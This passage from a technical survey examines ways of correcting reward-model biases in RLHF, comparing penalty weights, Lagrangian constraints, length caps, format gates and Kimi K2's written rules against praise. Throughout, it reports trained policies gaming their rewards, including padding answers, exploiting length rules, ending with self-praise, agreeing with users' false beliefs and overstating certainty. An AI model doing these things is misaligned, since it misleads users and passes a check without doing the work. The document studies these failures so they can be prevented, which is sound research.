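This function is concave on the whole interval, so its minimum is at an endpoint. It equals 1 at x = 0 and c at x = π/2. If c is below 1, the minimum is at π/2, where the feature is at twice its limit. If c is above 1, the minimum is at 0, where the feature disappears but the loss rises to 1. No value of c puts the minimum at π/6. In general, a weighted sum can miss any concave part of the trade-off curve, and a developer can't tell whether the desired level lies on such a part without solving the constrained problem.

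The second reason is that penalty weights are hard to tune. A weight has no meaning by itself, its effect is often nonlinear, and a value that works for one model may fail for another. Ramirez and colleagues trained a network to classify handwritten digits with at most half of its connections active. They repeatedly narrowed the range of possible weights and needed seven full training runs to find one that left 50.5% active, within their tolerance of one percentage point. Missing the target did little harm here, since training accuracy stayed above 99.9% even with a quarter of the connections active.

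The third reason is accountability. A team that raises a limit from 300 tokens to 400 has visibly relaxed its requirement. Lowering a penalty weight can have the same effect but looks like routine tuning. Without a stated level, nobody can check whether the model complies.

Ramirez and colleagues concede that penalties suit soft preferences and quantities with no clear threshold, and that moderately tuned penalties are often good enough. They also acknowledge that constrained training can be unstable and that a model trained this way can meet a requirement on its training data but violate it elsewhere, although the same can happen with penalties.

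The tuning argument is the most widely relevant to reward model biases, because a penalty's effect changes with the reward model and the KL weight. The relevance of the accountability argument depends on the feature. Few developers could say why answers should average 300 tokens rather than 320, so length is often closer to a soft preference. But a rule that training must not increase agreement with false beliefs has a natural level, which is the reference policy's rate of agreement with them.

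### When a penalty and a limit coincide

The cosine problem arises because the model is limited to a single x. A language model's policy is a probability distribution, so it can mix different values. Choosing x = 0 half the time and π/2 the other half gives an average feature level of 0.5 and an average loss of only 0.5, and at c = 1 this mixture also minimizes the penalized loss. If a policy can take any distribution over responses, every required average level that some policy can satisfy with a margin has a matching penalty weight. A real network can represent only some distributions, so this equivalence is an idealization for RLHF.

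Shapira and colleagues use it to derive the smallest penalty that stops training from increasing sycophancy. Take a prompt that implies a false belief, and let p be the share of the reference policy's responses that agree with it. The trained policy must agree at a rate of at most p. Among policies that meet this limit, they choose the one with the smallest KL divergence KL(π ‖ π*) from the ordinary RLHF optimum π*. The RLHF objective falls as this divergence grows, so the chosen policy also scores highest on that objective among the policies within the limit.

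The derivation has three steps.

1. The divergence from π* has one part due to the overall agreement rate and another due to the relative probabilities within the agreeing responses and within the correcting ones. Changing those relative probabilities does nothing to meet the requirement, so the closest policy keeps them and rescales the two groups.
2. Let m₁ be the average of exp(r/β) over the reference policy's agreeing responses, and m₀ the same average over its correcting responses. Under π*, the odds of agreement are p/(1 − p) · m₁/m₀. If m₁ is no larger than m₀, training does not increase agreement and the penalty is zero.
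3. Otherwise, the odds have to shrink by a factor of m₁/m₀ to return to their starting value. Subtracting λ from the reward of every agreeing response multiplies the odds by exp(−λ/β), which gives the required penalty:

λ* = max(0, β · log(m₁/m₀)).

Training with this penalty gives exactly the same policy as imposing the requirement, but λ* depends on β and on the whole distribution of rewards.

For example, suppose agreeing answers score 0 or 2 with equal probability, correcting answers always score 1, and the reference policy agrees 30% of the time. Both kinds of answer have an average score of 1, so the covariance rule predicts no drift under weak optimization. Stronger optimization favors the agreeing answers that score 2. The ratio m₁/m₀ is (e^(1/β) + e^(−1/β))/2, so the exact penalty is 0.434 at β = 1 and 0.770 at β = 1/3. The table shows how often the optimal policy agrees.

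| Penalty on agreement | β = 1 | β = 1/3 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40% | 81% |
| 0.434 | 30% | 54% |
| 0.770 | 23% | 30% |

A developer who tunes the penalty at β = 1 and later trains harder, at β = 1/3, gets 54% agreement. That is better than 81% but well above the intended 30%.

Stronger optimization can call for a smaller penalty. By the same reasoning, reducing agreement to 10% would require a penalty of 1.78 at β = 1 but only 1.22 at β = 1/3. A lower KL weight makes the policy more responsive to the penalty as well as to the bias.

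A separate penalty for every prompt would take a lot of computation and might not carry over to new prompts. Shapira and colleagues therefore also describe a single penalty that holds the average agreement rate across all false-belief prompts at its starting level. Agreement can then rise on some prompts if it falls on others. They did not train a policy with either version, and both versions assume that the developer knows which prompts imply false beliefs and can detect agreement reliably.

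### Finding the weight during training

The formula for λ* describes a policy at its optimum, which real training does not reach. The Lagrangian method instead adjusts the penalty as training proceeds. For an average length of at most 300 tokens, it repeats three steps:

1. Measure the violation. Sample a batch of responses from the current policy and compute its average length divided by 300, minus 1. A batch that averages 360 tokens has a violation of 0.2.
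2. Update the multiplier λ, which serves as the penalty weight. Add the violation times a step size η, and replace any negative result with zero. With η = 0.1, a violation of 0.2 raises λ by 0.02. A batch averaging 270 tokens would lower it by 0.01.
3. Update the policy. Take an ordinary reinforcement learning step with the reward r − λ · (length/300 − 1), then sample a new batch.

If the process settles, either the average length is 300, or it is below 300 and λ has fallen to zero. In the second case, training continues as if there were no requirement. A fixed penalty is the same procedure with η set to zero.

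The step size affects how quickly λ moves, but not the level training aims for, so it needs less precise tuning than a penalty weight. Ramirez and colleagues tested this on a small classification task in which the average predicted probability of one class had to be at least 70%. They tried the same 20 values, spanning six orders of magnitude, as penalty weights and as step sizes. None of the penalty weights came within a percentage point of the target, while 15 of the step sizes did, with an accuracy of 84%. The closest penalty weight produced an average of 75% and an accuracy of 74%.

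The researchers acknowledge that a finer search might have found a suitable penalty. A weight of 1 gave 54% and the next value tried, 2.15, gave 75%. The Lagrangian method's multiplier settled between them, at 1.83. In timing tests, the method made runs about 5% longer in one task and under 2% longer in another.

### Oscillation, noise and unreachable levels

The multiplier accumulates past violations, so it is still high when the average length first drops to 300. The policy therefore keeps shortening its responses below 300. The multiplier then falls, the responses grow again, and the cycle can repeat indefinitely.

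Li, Ju and Shroff (2026), in *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual*, illustrate this with two possible answers. The first earns a reward of 1 and the second earns 0, but the policy may give the first at most 30% of the time. The reference policy is already at that limit, so the best solution is to stay there with a multiplier of 1, which cancels the first answer's advantage. Standard updates oscillated without settling. Existing guarantees for such updates usually cover the average of the policies visited during training, but developers deploy the last one.

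Their remedy replaces the latest violation g_t with 2g_t − g_(t−1), which is g_t plus its most recent change. The multiplier then responds less when the violation is already shrinking. The modified method converged in the two-answer example.

They also trained a 7-billion-parameter model for helpfulness under a safety requirement, with large step sizes chosen to destabilize the standard method. The modified version met the requirement and kept a competitive reward, while the standard version ended with worse safety scores. The same models supplied the training signals and the final scores, so the result is evidence of stability rather than of better responses.

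Plain Lagrangian updates also fail on the cosine problem. To solve it, Ramirez and colleagues had to damp the multiplier by making it respond to the current violation as well as the accumulated total. The damped version found the right answer at all eight levels they tried. Damping adds another setting to tune, which offsets some of the method's advantage over a fixed penalty.

Sampling noise also affects the multiplier. If a policy agrees with false beliefs 5% of the time, a batch of 100 prompts that state false beliefs will typically show a rate between 3% and 7%, so the multiplier moves even when the policy has not changed. Smaller steps reduce this effect but make the multiplier slower to respond to real changes.

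Some levels are also unreachable. A 20-token average may be impossible for answers that need explanation, so the multiplier λ keeps growing until the penalty dominates the reward. Ramirez and colleagues point out that a multiplier that never stops growing is a useful warning sign. Li and colleagues assume in their convergence proof that some policy satisfies every requirement by some margin.

A requirement of zero agreement with false beliefs does not meet that condition. A policy that never agrees can exist, but no finite penalty produces it, because the optimal policy under any finite penalty gives some probability to every response the reference policy might write. Each tenfold reduction in the required odds of agreement adds about 2.3β to the penalty.

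### Limits on the reward score itself

An early attempt to use the Lagrangian method in RLHF limited the reward scores rather than a biased feature. In *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF* (2024, first appeared in 2023), Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues trained GPT-2 to write the next line of everyday conversations. One component of the reward measured how closely the wording matched the line a person had written, and the other measured whether the line had the same purpose, such as asking a question. An average of other automatic measures of text quality and diversity stood in for the true reward.

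The researchers first trained policies on one component at a time, without a KL penalty. As each component increased, the evaluation score rose and then fell, and the researchers called the component's value at this peak its proxy point. The two components were correlated, so the researchers also fitted a surface to the evaluation scores as a function of both. This surface peaked at a different pair of values from the two individual proxy points.

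They then tried several ways of using the joint proxy points as limits. The most successful kept the policy as close as possible to the starting model while requiring each component to equal its proxy point. Requiring each component to be at least that high did almost as well. Both beat ordinary PPO with fixed weights on the components. Maximizing the combined reward with the proxy points as upper limits did worse, which the researchers attributed to unstable training. They also had to stabilize the multipliers in the other versions, for example by bounding them.

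When training ran three times as long as planned, the equality version remained more stable than PPO. Moving the thresholds up or down by 10% reduced performance, and the separate turning points worked less well than the joint ones.

These results favor limits over fixed weights, but the limits also needed tuning. Finding the proxy points took 10 training runs, the same number the researchers allowed for tuning PPO's weights. They also developed a version that searches for the thresholds within a single, longer run. Every version needs some access to the true reward or a substitute for it.

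Dai and colleagues later tested the approach with learned reward models, using a larger model's score as the true reward. The proxy reward stayed near its threshold, but the true reward kept changing. This can happen because a score combines quality and bias, so a policy can hold the total steady while adding padding and losing substance. Limiting the score therefore does not control the bias the way limiting length or agreement does.

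### Constrained training in 2025 and 2026

More recently, in *LACONIC*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) applied the Lagrangian method directly to length, training small reasoning models on math problems with a limit on average response length. The basic length term, (length − budget)/budget, rewards a response for getting shorter even when it is already under budget, and in their tests it drove the policy toward extremely short answers. They replaced negative values with zero, so that responses within the budget receive no penalty, but kept updating the multiplier from the average with negative values included.

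They also put a ceiling on the multiplier, because a very high one could make a short wrong answer score better than a long correct one. Once the multiplier reaches the ceiling, the policy is no longer guaranteed to meet the budget. In theory, this clipping can reduce accuracy by up to the budget divided by the maximum response length. That is about 50 percentage points for a budget of 2,000 tokens and a maximum of about 4,000, so the measurements are more informative than the theoretical bound. The table gives averages over four math benchmarks for DeepScaleR-1.5B.

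| Training | Accuracy | Tokens per response |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 51.1% | 5,176 |
| GRPO without a length term | 48.4% | 3,484 |
| Length-based reward with a fixed coefficient | 47.2% | 3,277 |
| Adaptive multiplier, budget of 2,000 | 50.3% | 2,462 |

The adaptive multiplier outperformed the fixed coefficient on both measures, although the comparison includes only one fixed setting. GRPO alone shortened responses by a third, presumably because training cut them off at about 4,000 tokens.

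The adaptive method's average on the benchmarks was still above its training budget. A second model, trained with a budget of 1,500 tokens, averaged 2,914. The budget applied to the mix of problems used in training, and answers to harder test problems were longer. *Leash* (2025) describes a similar method that raises a length penalty when responses average more than a target and lowers it when they average less.

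GRPO complicates these methods because it rescales the rewards within each group of responses. *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* (Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues, 2026) shows that if a developer subtracts the penalty before dividing by the group's standard deviation, changing one multiplier also changes the influence of the reward and of every other requirement. In the extreme case where all responses in a group have the same task reward and differ only in length, the standard deviation is proportional to λ, so dividing by it cancels λ, and a tiny multiplier has the same effect as a large one. Liu and colleagues subtract the penalty before dividing.

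Girgis and colleagues instead rescale the reward and each violation separately, then combine them using the multipliers. This improved compliance in a grid navigation task, simulated driving and math problems while maintaining or improving task performance. Rescaling separately means training no longer follows the original constrained objective exactly. It also can't help when every response in a group violates the requirement equally, because GRPO cancels any penalty the whole group shares.

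People can interpret and check a requirement stated as a rate of behavior, such as violations in at most 1% of cases. Limits on a learned score are harder to interpret. *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (2025) applies an adaptive multiplier to direct preference optimization, which trains a policy on preference pairs without a separate reinforcement learning stage. As intended, the multiplier rose while a harmfulness score exceeded its limit and fell afterward. A looser limit made the model more helpful but less harmless, and the researchers chose 1.495 because it balanced the two well. A limit chosen this way is a tuned setting, much like a penalty weight, and it loses most of the accountability that a stated rate of behavior provides.

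*Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) instead replaces the adaptive multiplier with a fixed weight and penalizes only violations of the limit. Ramirez and colleagues explicitly exclude penalties of this kind from their criticism. In the idealized setting, if the penalty applies to the amount by which an average exceeds its limit, any weight above the exact multiplier gives the same policy. In the earlier agreement example, a weight of 1 on the agreement rate's excess over 30% would hold the rate at 30% at both KL weights, without retuning as optimization gets stronger.

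## Caps, length penalties and format rules

Many length corrections are simpler than an adaptive multiplier, which holds an average at a chosen level. They act on one response at a time, using a program that counts the tokens and then truncates the response, withholds its reward or subtracts a penalty. The policy can't game the token count, but it can still get excess reward from the reward model wherever the rule doesn't remove it.

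### What each rule leaves in place

Suppose the reward model scores answers 0.5 points too high for every 100 tokens of length, and the developer wants answers of at most 400 tokens. The table shows how the reward changes when the policy adds 100 tokens of padding.

| Correction | Below 400 tokens | Above 400 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| None | +0.5 | +0.5 |
| Truncation at 400 | +0.5 | No such responses |
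| Zero reward above 400 | +0.5 | 0, after losing the whole reward |
| Ramp that deducts 2 points between 400 and 500 | +0.5 | −1.5 until 500 |
| Charge of 1.0 per 100 tokens above 400 | +0.5 | −0.5 |
| Target of 400, with a charge of 1.0 per 100 tokens of deviation | +1.5 | −0.5 |
| Charge of 0.5 per 100 tokens at every length | 0 | 0 |

The penalty of 1.0 above 400 tokens outweighs the excess reward for length there, so responses stop growing at 400. The penalty doesn't apply below 400, so when a question needs only 150 tokens, padding the answer to 400 still raises its reward by 1.25 points. Under the optimal policy, that gain multiplies the odds of the padded version by about 12 at β = 0.5 and by about 150 at β = 0.25. Both versions are within the limit, so a compliance check would miss the padding, and a larger penalty above 400 would not reduce it.

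If a reward model over-scores answers by 0.5 points per 100 tokens, a length penalty of the same size cancels the bias exactly, and padding no longer raises the reward. This works only if the bias is linear in length. Suppose the bias is instead 0.8 points per 100 tokens up to 300 tokens and 0.2 after that, which still averages 0.5 over a 600-token answer. With the same penalty, each additional 100 tokens adds a net 0.3 points below 300 tokens and subtracts 0.3 above. A 100-token answer then gains 0.6 points by growing to 300 tokens, and a 600-token answer gains 0.9 by shrinking to 300, so the correction creates a new preference for 300-token answers.

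### Truncation, zero reward and ramps

Truncation stops generation at a length limit. If the policy's answers are already close to that limit when training starts, the reward can only rise much through changes other than length. Singhal and colleagues came close to testing this by accident with a dataset of technical questions, where the starting model's answers were already near the limit. On that dataset, 53% of the gain in reward came from something other than length, against 2% on WebGPT. They suggest the limit as one reason, though the reward for technical answers may also depend more on content.

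Truncation alone does not penalize a policy for reaching the length limit. *CoRe* (Wen, Sun et al., 2026) describes a model that rewrites search queries at TikTok, which retrains it every week. Each rewrite had a maximum length, but the policy still learned to raise its reward by being verbose. This would have looked like continued improvement from the reward metrics alone. The team caught it because it also tracked other statistics, including length and how often rewrites ended on their own. It then multiplied the reward by two factors, one that shrinks as a rewrite exceeds a target length and one that applies if the limit cut the rewrite off. Both penalties are mild for a single rewrite but add up when the policy drifts toward long, cut-off text.

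Setting the reward to zero above a length limit is harsher, but zero may not be a punishment, because reward model scores have no natural zero. The starting model in Singhal and colleagues' WebGPT experiment had an average score of −0.45, so a reward of zero for overlong answers would at first have encouraged them. The rule also gives no signal about which responses to prefer when every response in a GRPO group is over the limit, because they all receive the same reward.

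*DAPO* (2025), an open training system for math reasoning from ByteDance, Tsinghua University and the University of Hong Kong, uses a ramp instead. A correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one −1. With L as the maximum length and C as the width of the ramp, a response of n tokens also receives

- 0 if n ≤ L − C,
- (L − C − n)/C if n is between L − C and L,
- −1 if n > L.

In the experiments, L was 20,480 and C was 4,096, so the deduction began at 16,384 tokens. A correct answer of 18,432 tokens received a reward of 0.5. A correct answer just under the maximum length received about 0, which was still more than any wrong answer could receive.

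The ramp was meant to reduce noise in the reward. If training punishes every cut-off response, a sound solution that is slightly too long gets the same reward as a wrong one, and the model may learn to avoid good reasoning. Leaving cut-off responses out of the updates raised the score on AIME 2024, a set of hard competition problems, from 30 to 36. Adding the ramp later raised it from 38 to 41. The team added its techniques one after another, so these gains may depend on the order.

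With a learned reward model, the length penalty would need to rise much more steeply than DAPO's. DAPO's penalty rises by about 0.024 points per 100 tokens, which is enough when a program checks the answers but would barely offset a reward that is 0.5 points too high.

Responses can also grow for reasons unrelated to the reward. GRPO normally averages the loss within each response before averaging across responses, so each token in a long response counts for less. According to *DAPO*, this means that gibberish and repetition in long responses are barely penalized. Weighting all tokens equally added only one point to the score but made response length grow more steadily.

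### Early experiments with length

In 2023, a reward based only on token count could do most of what a learned reward model did. Singhal and colleagues replaced the reward model with the formula 1 − |length/L − 1|, where L was a target of 120 to 250 tokens, depending on the dataset. The table shows how often simulated annotators preferred the trained policies' answers to the starting model's.

| Method | WebGPT | Technical questions | Dialogues |
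|---|---|---|---|
| PPO with a learned reward model | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| PPO with the length formula | 56% | 59% | 64% |
| The same, without a KL penalty | 53% | 58% | 51% |
| Longest of eight samples, no training | 48% | 57% | 52% |

The annotators' bias toward length can't fully explain these results. On WebGPT, the longest of eight samples averaged 141 tokens and the length-trained policy's answers averaged 118, yet the annotators preferred the policy's answers more often. The researchers suspect that the KL penalty discouraged repetitive filler, so the policy reached its target length with more descriptive text.

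Kim and Seo (2024), in *Rethinking the Role of Proxy Rewards in Language Model Alignment*, found that the effect does not last. They rewarded each response by its word count, with no target, and trained for up to 5,000 steps, while Singhal and colleagues had stopped at 400 or earlier. The score from a 34-billion-parameter reward model, used as the gold standard, rose for the first 1,000 to 1,500 steps and then fell steadily. A penalty for repeated phrases softened the decline, and adding a measure of relevance to the question largely prevented it. The most reliable version rewarded length only on open-ended questions and rewarded similarity to a reference answer on the rest. If the value of length depends this much on the question, a single per-token penalty cannot suit every question.

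Singhal and colleagues also tried to stop outputs from getting longer. Each cell below gives the average output length in tokens and how often simulated annotators preferred the policy to one trained with standard PPO. "Failed" means the reward did not rise during training.

| Training | WebGPT | Technical questions | Dialogues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 100, 42% | 203, 42% | 59, 37% |
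| Standard PPO | 230, 50% | 257, 50% | 94, 50% |
| KL weight raised from 0.04 to 0.12 | 120, 45% | 250, 45% | 97, 43% |
| Rewards rescaled by their running mean and spread | 128, 49% | 249, 46% | 82, 41% |
| Overlong responses swapped out before updates | 127, 48% | Failed | Failed |
| Linear length penalty | Failed | Failed | 72, 44% |

On WebGPT, two of the interventions removed most of the added length with almost no loss in preference. No intervention worked on all three datasets, and length always ended above its starting level. The linear penalty added (1 − length/N) · σ to the reward, where N was a maximum length and σ the recent standard deviation of the rewards. It therefore reduced the reward by σ/N per token, an amount unrelated to how much the reward model over-rewarded length. Stricter versions generally made training fail more often. The researchers concluded that the main source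 of the problem was the reward model rather than PPO.

### Target lengths in the prompt

A developer can also let the prompt set the length. In *L1*, Aggarwal and Welleck (2025) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model on math problems that ended with an instruction such as "Think for 2,000 tokens." They chose each target at random between 100 and 4,000 tokens. The reward was 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, minus 0.0003 for each token above or below the target.

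This version, L1-Exact, penalizes answers that are shorter than the target as well as those that are longer. A correct answer that is 1,000 tokens too short earns 0.7, so training rewards the model for continuing to reason after it has solved the problem. A correct answer more than 3,333 tokens from its target scores below a wrong answer that hits the target.

A second version, L1-Max, treats the number as a maximum. With n as the response length, a correct answer earns

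α · (target − n) + 0.5, limited to the range from 0 to 1,

and a wrong answer earns nothing. A correct answer exactly at the maximum earns 0.5. If α is again 0.0003, finishing 1,000 tokens early raises that to 0.8, and the incentive to be brief disappears about 1,700 tokens below the maximum. Correct answers slightly over the maximum still beat wrong ones. Aggarwal and Welleck avoided a hard cutoff because GRPO needs a gradual change in reward to learn from.

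On math problems, average lengths came within about 3% of the requested length. On other kinds of questions, the error was 20% to 40%. Because these figures use averages, responses that are too long and too short can cancel out. L1-Exact was about one percentage point less accurate than the same model trained without length control, mainly because of AIME problems, where the unrestricted model sometimes reasoned at great length. L1-Max matched the unrestricted model. With budgets of 512 and 1,024 tokens, both versions were 20 to 25 percentage points more accurate than a method that cuts off reasoning at the limit.

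The South Korean model HyperCLOVA X THINK was trained with both versions. According to the *HyperCLOVA X THINK Technical Report* (2025), its developers used the exact reward for about 300 steps to teach length control, then the maximum reward for about 100 steps to shorten the reasoning where possible.

L1's reward comes from checking answers, so it has no bias toward length. Only the penalty for deviation enforces the length target in the prompt, so with a reward model that favored longer answers, the penalty would have to outweigh that bias to keep the policy from exceeding the target.

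### Rescaling rewards within a group

Li, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs*, multiply the reward by a length factor instead of subtracting a charge. Their method, group relative reward rescaling (GR3), gives a response with reward R and length n the new reward

R / (1 + α · n/m),

where m is the average length of the group of responses to the same prompt. With α = 0.33, the setting for math and code, a response of average length keeps 75% of its reward. One twice as long keeps 60%, and one half as long keeps 86%.

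With a subtracted penalty, the policy can raise its reward by writing less, even if the answer gets worse. In Li and colleagues' tests, every penalty weight they tried led to rapid shortening and a lower task reward. GR3's multiplication is meant to prevent this. A response with a reward near zero gains almost nothing from being short, and the incentive to be brief grows as answers improve. Other methods do something similar by penalizing length only when an answer is correct, but a reward model's continuous scores have no clear equivalent of "correct." Using a score threshold instead made responses shorter than the starting model's and gave lower rewards than plain GRPO.

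GR3 has no length limit, so it applies some pressure toward brevity at every length. It also has no fixed reference length, so the factors stay the same if every response in a group doubles in length. The rewards must be positive, because shrinking a negative reward toward zero would favor long responses. In their chat experiments, Li and colleagues meet this condition by converting each score into a number between 0 and 1 that reflects how far the response beats a reference answer.

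They want a response with the group's highest reward and average length to stay at or above the group's average after rescaling, so they run a short trial and keep the largest α that achieves this at least 99.9% of the time. Some good responses will be penalized whatever the α, because when all the responses in a group are equally good, GRPO's rescaling makes even a tiny length term decisive. The researchers therefore drop groups in which every response has the maximum reward.

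Two Qwen3 models were trained for chat against a public reward model. AI judges scored their responses on two benchmarks of open-ended requests, Arena-Hard-Auto and AlpacaEval.

| Model and training | Arena-Hard-Auto score | Mean tokens | AlpacaEval score | Mean tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, before training | 77.2 | 1,171 | 50.2 | 778 |
| Qwen3-8B, plain GRPO | 90.6 | 2,343 | 53.5 | 1,670 |
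| Qwen3-8B, GR3 | 92.8 | 1,178 | 55.8 | 765 |
| Qwen3-4B, before training | 66.6 | 1,139 | 40.1 | 737 |
| Qwen3-4B, plain GRPO | 85.8 | 2,374 | 33.9 | 1,993 |
| Qwen3-4B, GR3 | 85.9 | 1,377 | 44.1 | 859 |

On the larger model, plain GRPO doubled the length of Arena-Hard-Auto answers, while GR3 left it almost unchanged and scored 2.2 points higher. That gap is small, but these scores are not adjusted for length, so a judge biased toward long answers would have favored plain GRPO. On AlpacaEval, which does adjust for length, plain GRPO lowered the smaller model's score and GR3 raised it.

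The chat runs used an α of 0.00133, so doubling the length of an average response lowers its reward by about 0.1%. A penalty this small can still matter because the converted reward flattens out near 1. If doubling a response's length adds 0.5 points to the raw score, padding raises the penalized reward until the converted reward reaches about 0.997, and lowers it after that. This fits what happened in training, where responses first grew longer and then shrank as performance leveled off. Under GR3, padding therefore still raises the reward early in training, and a stronger length bias in the reward model would delay the turning point.

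### Questions that need long answers

A fixed length limit does the most harm on hard questions. Li and colleagues compared several methods on AIME 2024 and on MATH500, which is generally easier. Correct answers that exceed the limits in the table receive no reward.

| Training | AIME 2024 score | Mean tokens | MATH500 score | Mean tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain GRPO | 41.0 | 12,885 | 87.2 | 5,788 |
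| 8k-token limit | 34.8 | 6,684 | 87.6 | 2,918 |
| 4k-token limit | 32.5 | 3,419 | 86.5 | 1,438 |
| Penalty relative to the group's spread | 41.3 | 10,412 | 60.5 | 1,265 |
| GR3 | 44.0 | 8,760 | 88.7 | 2,405 |

The 4k limit lowered scores by less than one point on MATH500 but by 8.5 points on AIME. A developer who tested only on MATH500, which has easier problems, would conclude that the limit barely affected performance.

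The fourth method fails in the opposite direction. It measures each correct response's length in standard deviations from the group's average. On easy problems the responses are all about the same length, so a few extra tokens count as an extreme deviation, and the policy learns to cut essential steps. When asked to rotate the complex number 7 + 2i by 90 degrees, one model trained this way wrote a single garbled line and answered −2i instead of the correct −2 + 7i.

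Penalties that ramp up with length can also reduce accuracy. *Learning to Learn from Context* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning made a model's reasoning and answers much longer, which the researchers suspected was reward hacking. They added a penalty that began at 8,000 tokens and removed the whole reward at 16,000. Accuracy on CL-bench, their main benchmark, fell from 24.6% to 20.9%. The penalized model's reasoning averaged 4,012 tokens, about half the length at which the penalty began, so the penalty affected more than the longest responses. The researchers think the extra length had helped on tasks with many steps.

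One remedy is to set different limits for different tasks. The Chinese developer Moonshot did this for its model Kimi K2, according to the *Kimi K2 Technical Report* (2025). Each type of task has its own token budget, and training cuts off and penalizes responses that exceed it. Moonshot wanted to allow long reasoning on complex problems while keeping other responses short. The budgets do not correct any excess reward for length among responses that stay within them.

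For models that reason before they answer, a length rule must specify whether it counts the reasoning, the answer, or both. In *Zero Reinforcement Learning Towards General Domains* (2025), training without a length penalty made the answers grow rapidly while the reasoning stayed about the same length. With a penalty, both grew at a moderate pace. A limit on total length alone would not have distinguished long reasoning from a padded answer.

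### Loopholes that stay within length

Some policies satisfy a length rule in ways that defeat its purpose, as with the cut-off rewrites at TikTok and the one-line answer about complex numbers. Policies can also exploit rules that reward length. In *Chart-RVR* (2025), models trained to explain charts received a bonus for longer reasoning, and in some runs they padded it with blank lines or repeated text. This usually happened early in training and could make the policy collapse permanently. Introducing the bonus gradually helped.

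The bias can also favor short answers. In *Beyond Monolithic Rewards* (2025), a model that handles images and text learned to give short, often incomplete answers while its accuracy reward rose. The researchers added a penalty that applies only to wrong answers and is measured against the shortest correct answer in the group. This kept response lengths stable without forcing correct answers to grow. A length cap, added on the assumption that reward models always favor length, would not have addressed this problem.

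Padding also takes recognizable forms, which a total token count doesn't measure separately. *Writing-Zero* (2025) found that a creative writing model trained against a conventional reward model often ended its work by praising or justifying what it had just written. These additions averaged 417 of 1,872 units of length, or 22%. In a model trained with a different kind of reward, they averaged 58 of 1,292. A length cap might remove part of the story instead of the self-praise, so a rule against self-praise is more direct.

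### How little data creates a format bias

Format rules target features such as lists, bold text and emojis. Keeping biases toward these features out of the data instead is hard, because a few biased pairs can teach a reward model to prefer a format. In experiments by Zhang and colleagues, biased pairs that made up only 0.14% of the data, or about 100 pairs at most, raised the preference for lists from 51% to 71.5%. The preference for bold text rose from 57.5% to 61% when biased pairs made up 0.14% of the data, and to 88% when they made up 0.70%.

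Policies trained against these reward models used more lists and bold text than before. This happened even with the reward model that had seen no formatted pairs, perhaps because it still slightly preferred bold text. Methods that keep generating and scoring new responses during training, including PPO, amplified the bias more than training once on a fixed set of pairs.

A format rule can also apply to the training data, such as deleting every pair with lists or bold text. In a later experiment, Zhang and colleagues found that this rule removed 57% of the pairs. The resulting reward model was nearly neutral on format, but its accuracy fell from 71.4% to 64.4% on hard chat comparisons and from 83.1% to 75.5% on safety comparisons. Applying a rule to the policy's responses avoids this loss because the reward model keeps all its training data.

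### Format checks

A program can count bullet points, bold phrases and emojis almost as reliably as it can count tokens. The strictest way to use such a count is as a gate, which gives no reward to a response that fails the check, however good it is otherwise. Gates have the same weaknesses as a zero reward above a length limit. The reward for failing must be lower than any passing response could earn, and a group in which every response fails provides no training signal. A gate that allows up to five bullet points also leaves an incentive to use all five.

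Partial credit avoids the problem of groups that fail entirely. *Chart-RVR* awards 0.5 points if a model's reconstruction of a chart's data is valid JSON and another 0.5 if it contains the words "columns" and "rows." This helps early in training, but unlike a gate, it lets a response earn these points with the wrong numbers in the table.

Gates can also reject good responses that the program parses incorrectly. Math answers can be written in many equivalent forms, and a checker that doesn't recognize one of them will mark a correct answer wrong. *DAPO* avoids this by rewriting problems so that every answer is a whole number.

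Software can also enforce a format as the model generates text. Kimi K2 sometimes made formatting errors when calling external tools, so Moonshot built a component that permits only tokens that fit the required template. A similar filter could block emojis on every prompt, however strongly the policy had been optimized, but it would not change the policy's learned tendency to use them.

Kimi K2's training used code to check whether responses followed instructions about length or style, and a language model to check instructions that required more judgment. The *Kimi K2 Technical Report* also describes an extra check for responses that falsely claim to have followed an instruction. This check is unnecessary when code counts the tokens, but a language model that reads the claim might wrongly judge that the instruction was followed.

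A total ban suits emojis better than lists. Few answers are worse without emojis, but a recipe or installation steps are easier to follow as a list. Kimi K2's guidelines allow for this by discouraging long lists unless the request specifically requires one. That exception makes the rule more sensible, but a program can no longer check it just by counting list items.

### Kimi K2's rule against praise

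Kimi K2's training also included written rules against flattery and self-justification. One forbids opening a response with a compliment to the user or the question, such as "Good question!" Another targets any sentence that explains why the response is good, the habit that *Writing-Zero* measured. A broader guideline discourages unwarranted flattery anywhere in the response.

Kimi K2's written rules, such as the one against opening with praise, read like hard constraints, but a trained language model enforces them. During training, a version of Kimi K2 compared pairs of responses according to the guidelines and ranked them. Moonshot could mark some guidelines as mandatory, but the model could weigh the others against its own judgment. A response that opened with praise could therefore still win if the model rated the rest of it highly enough.

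A strict rule works well for opening compliments because they always appear in the same place and almost never help the user. Checking the first sentence against a short list of phrases would catch the most common versions but miss a compliment in the second sentence. Neither a phrase list nor Moonshot's rule would stop a response that skips the compliment but endorses the user's mistake.

According to the technical report, the guidelines as a whole may have the side effect of favoring confident, assertive responses even when a question is ambiguous or subjective, so the model may sometimes overstate its certainty. The report attributes this to a ban on disclaimers and hedges such as "I might be wrong," and to a preference for a single clear answer when users ask for a recommendation, not to the rule against praise. It gives no measurement of the effect.

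Moonshot's ban on hedging is based only on wording, so it penalizes useful hedges along with empty ones. Unlike compliments, some hedges are needed to tell the reader that the evidence is weak. Reward models already tend to score hedged answers lower than confident ones, and the ban reinforces that bias. Moonshot suggests that future versions could handle uncertainty in a more fine-grained way, which would require a judge that can identify when doubt is justified.

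## Correcting the reward model itself

A fixed penalty cannot correct a bias toward a feature, such as agreement or hedging, that helps on some prompts and hurts on others. Suppose a reward model adds 1 point whenever a response agrees with the user, while agreement is really worth 1 point when the user is right and −1 when the user is wrong. A penalty of c leaves a bonus of 1 − c in both cases, so no value of c both rewards agreement with true claims and punishes agreement with false ones.

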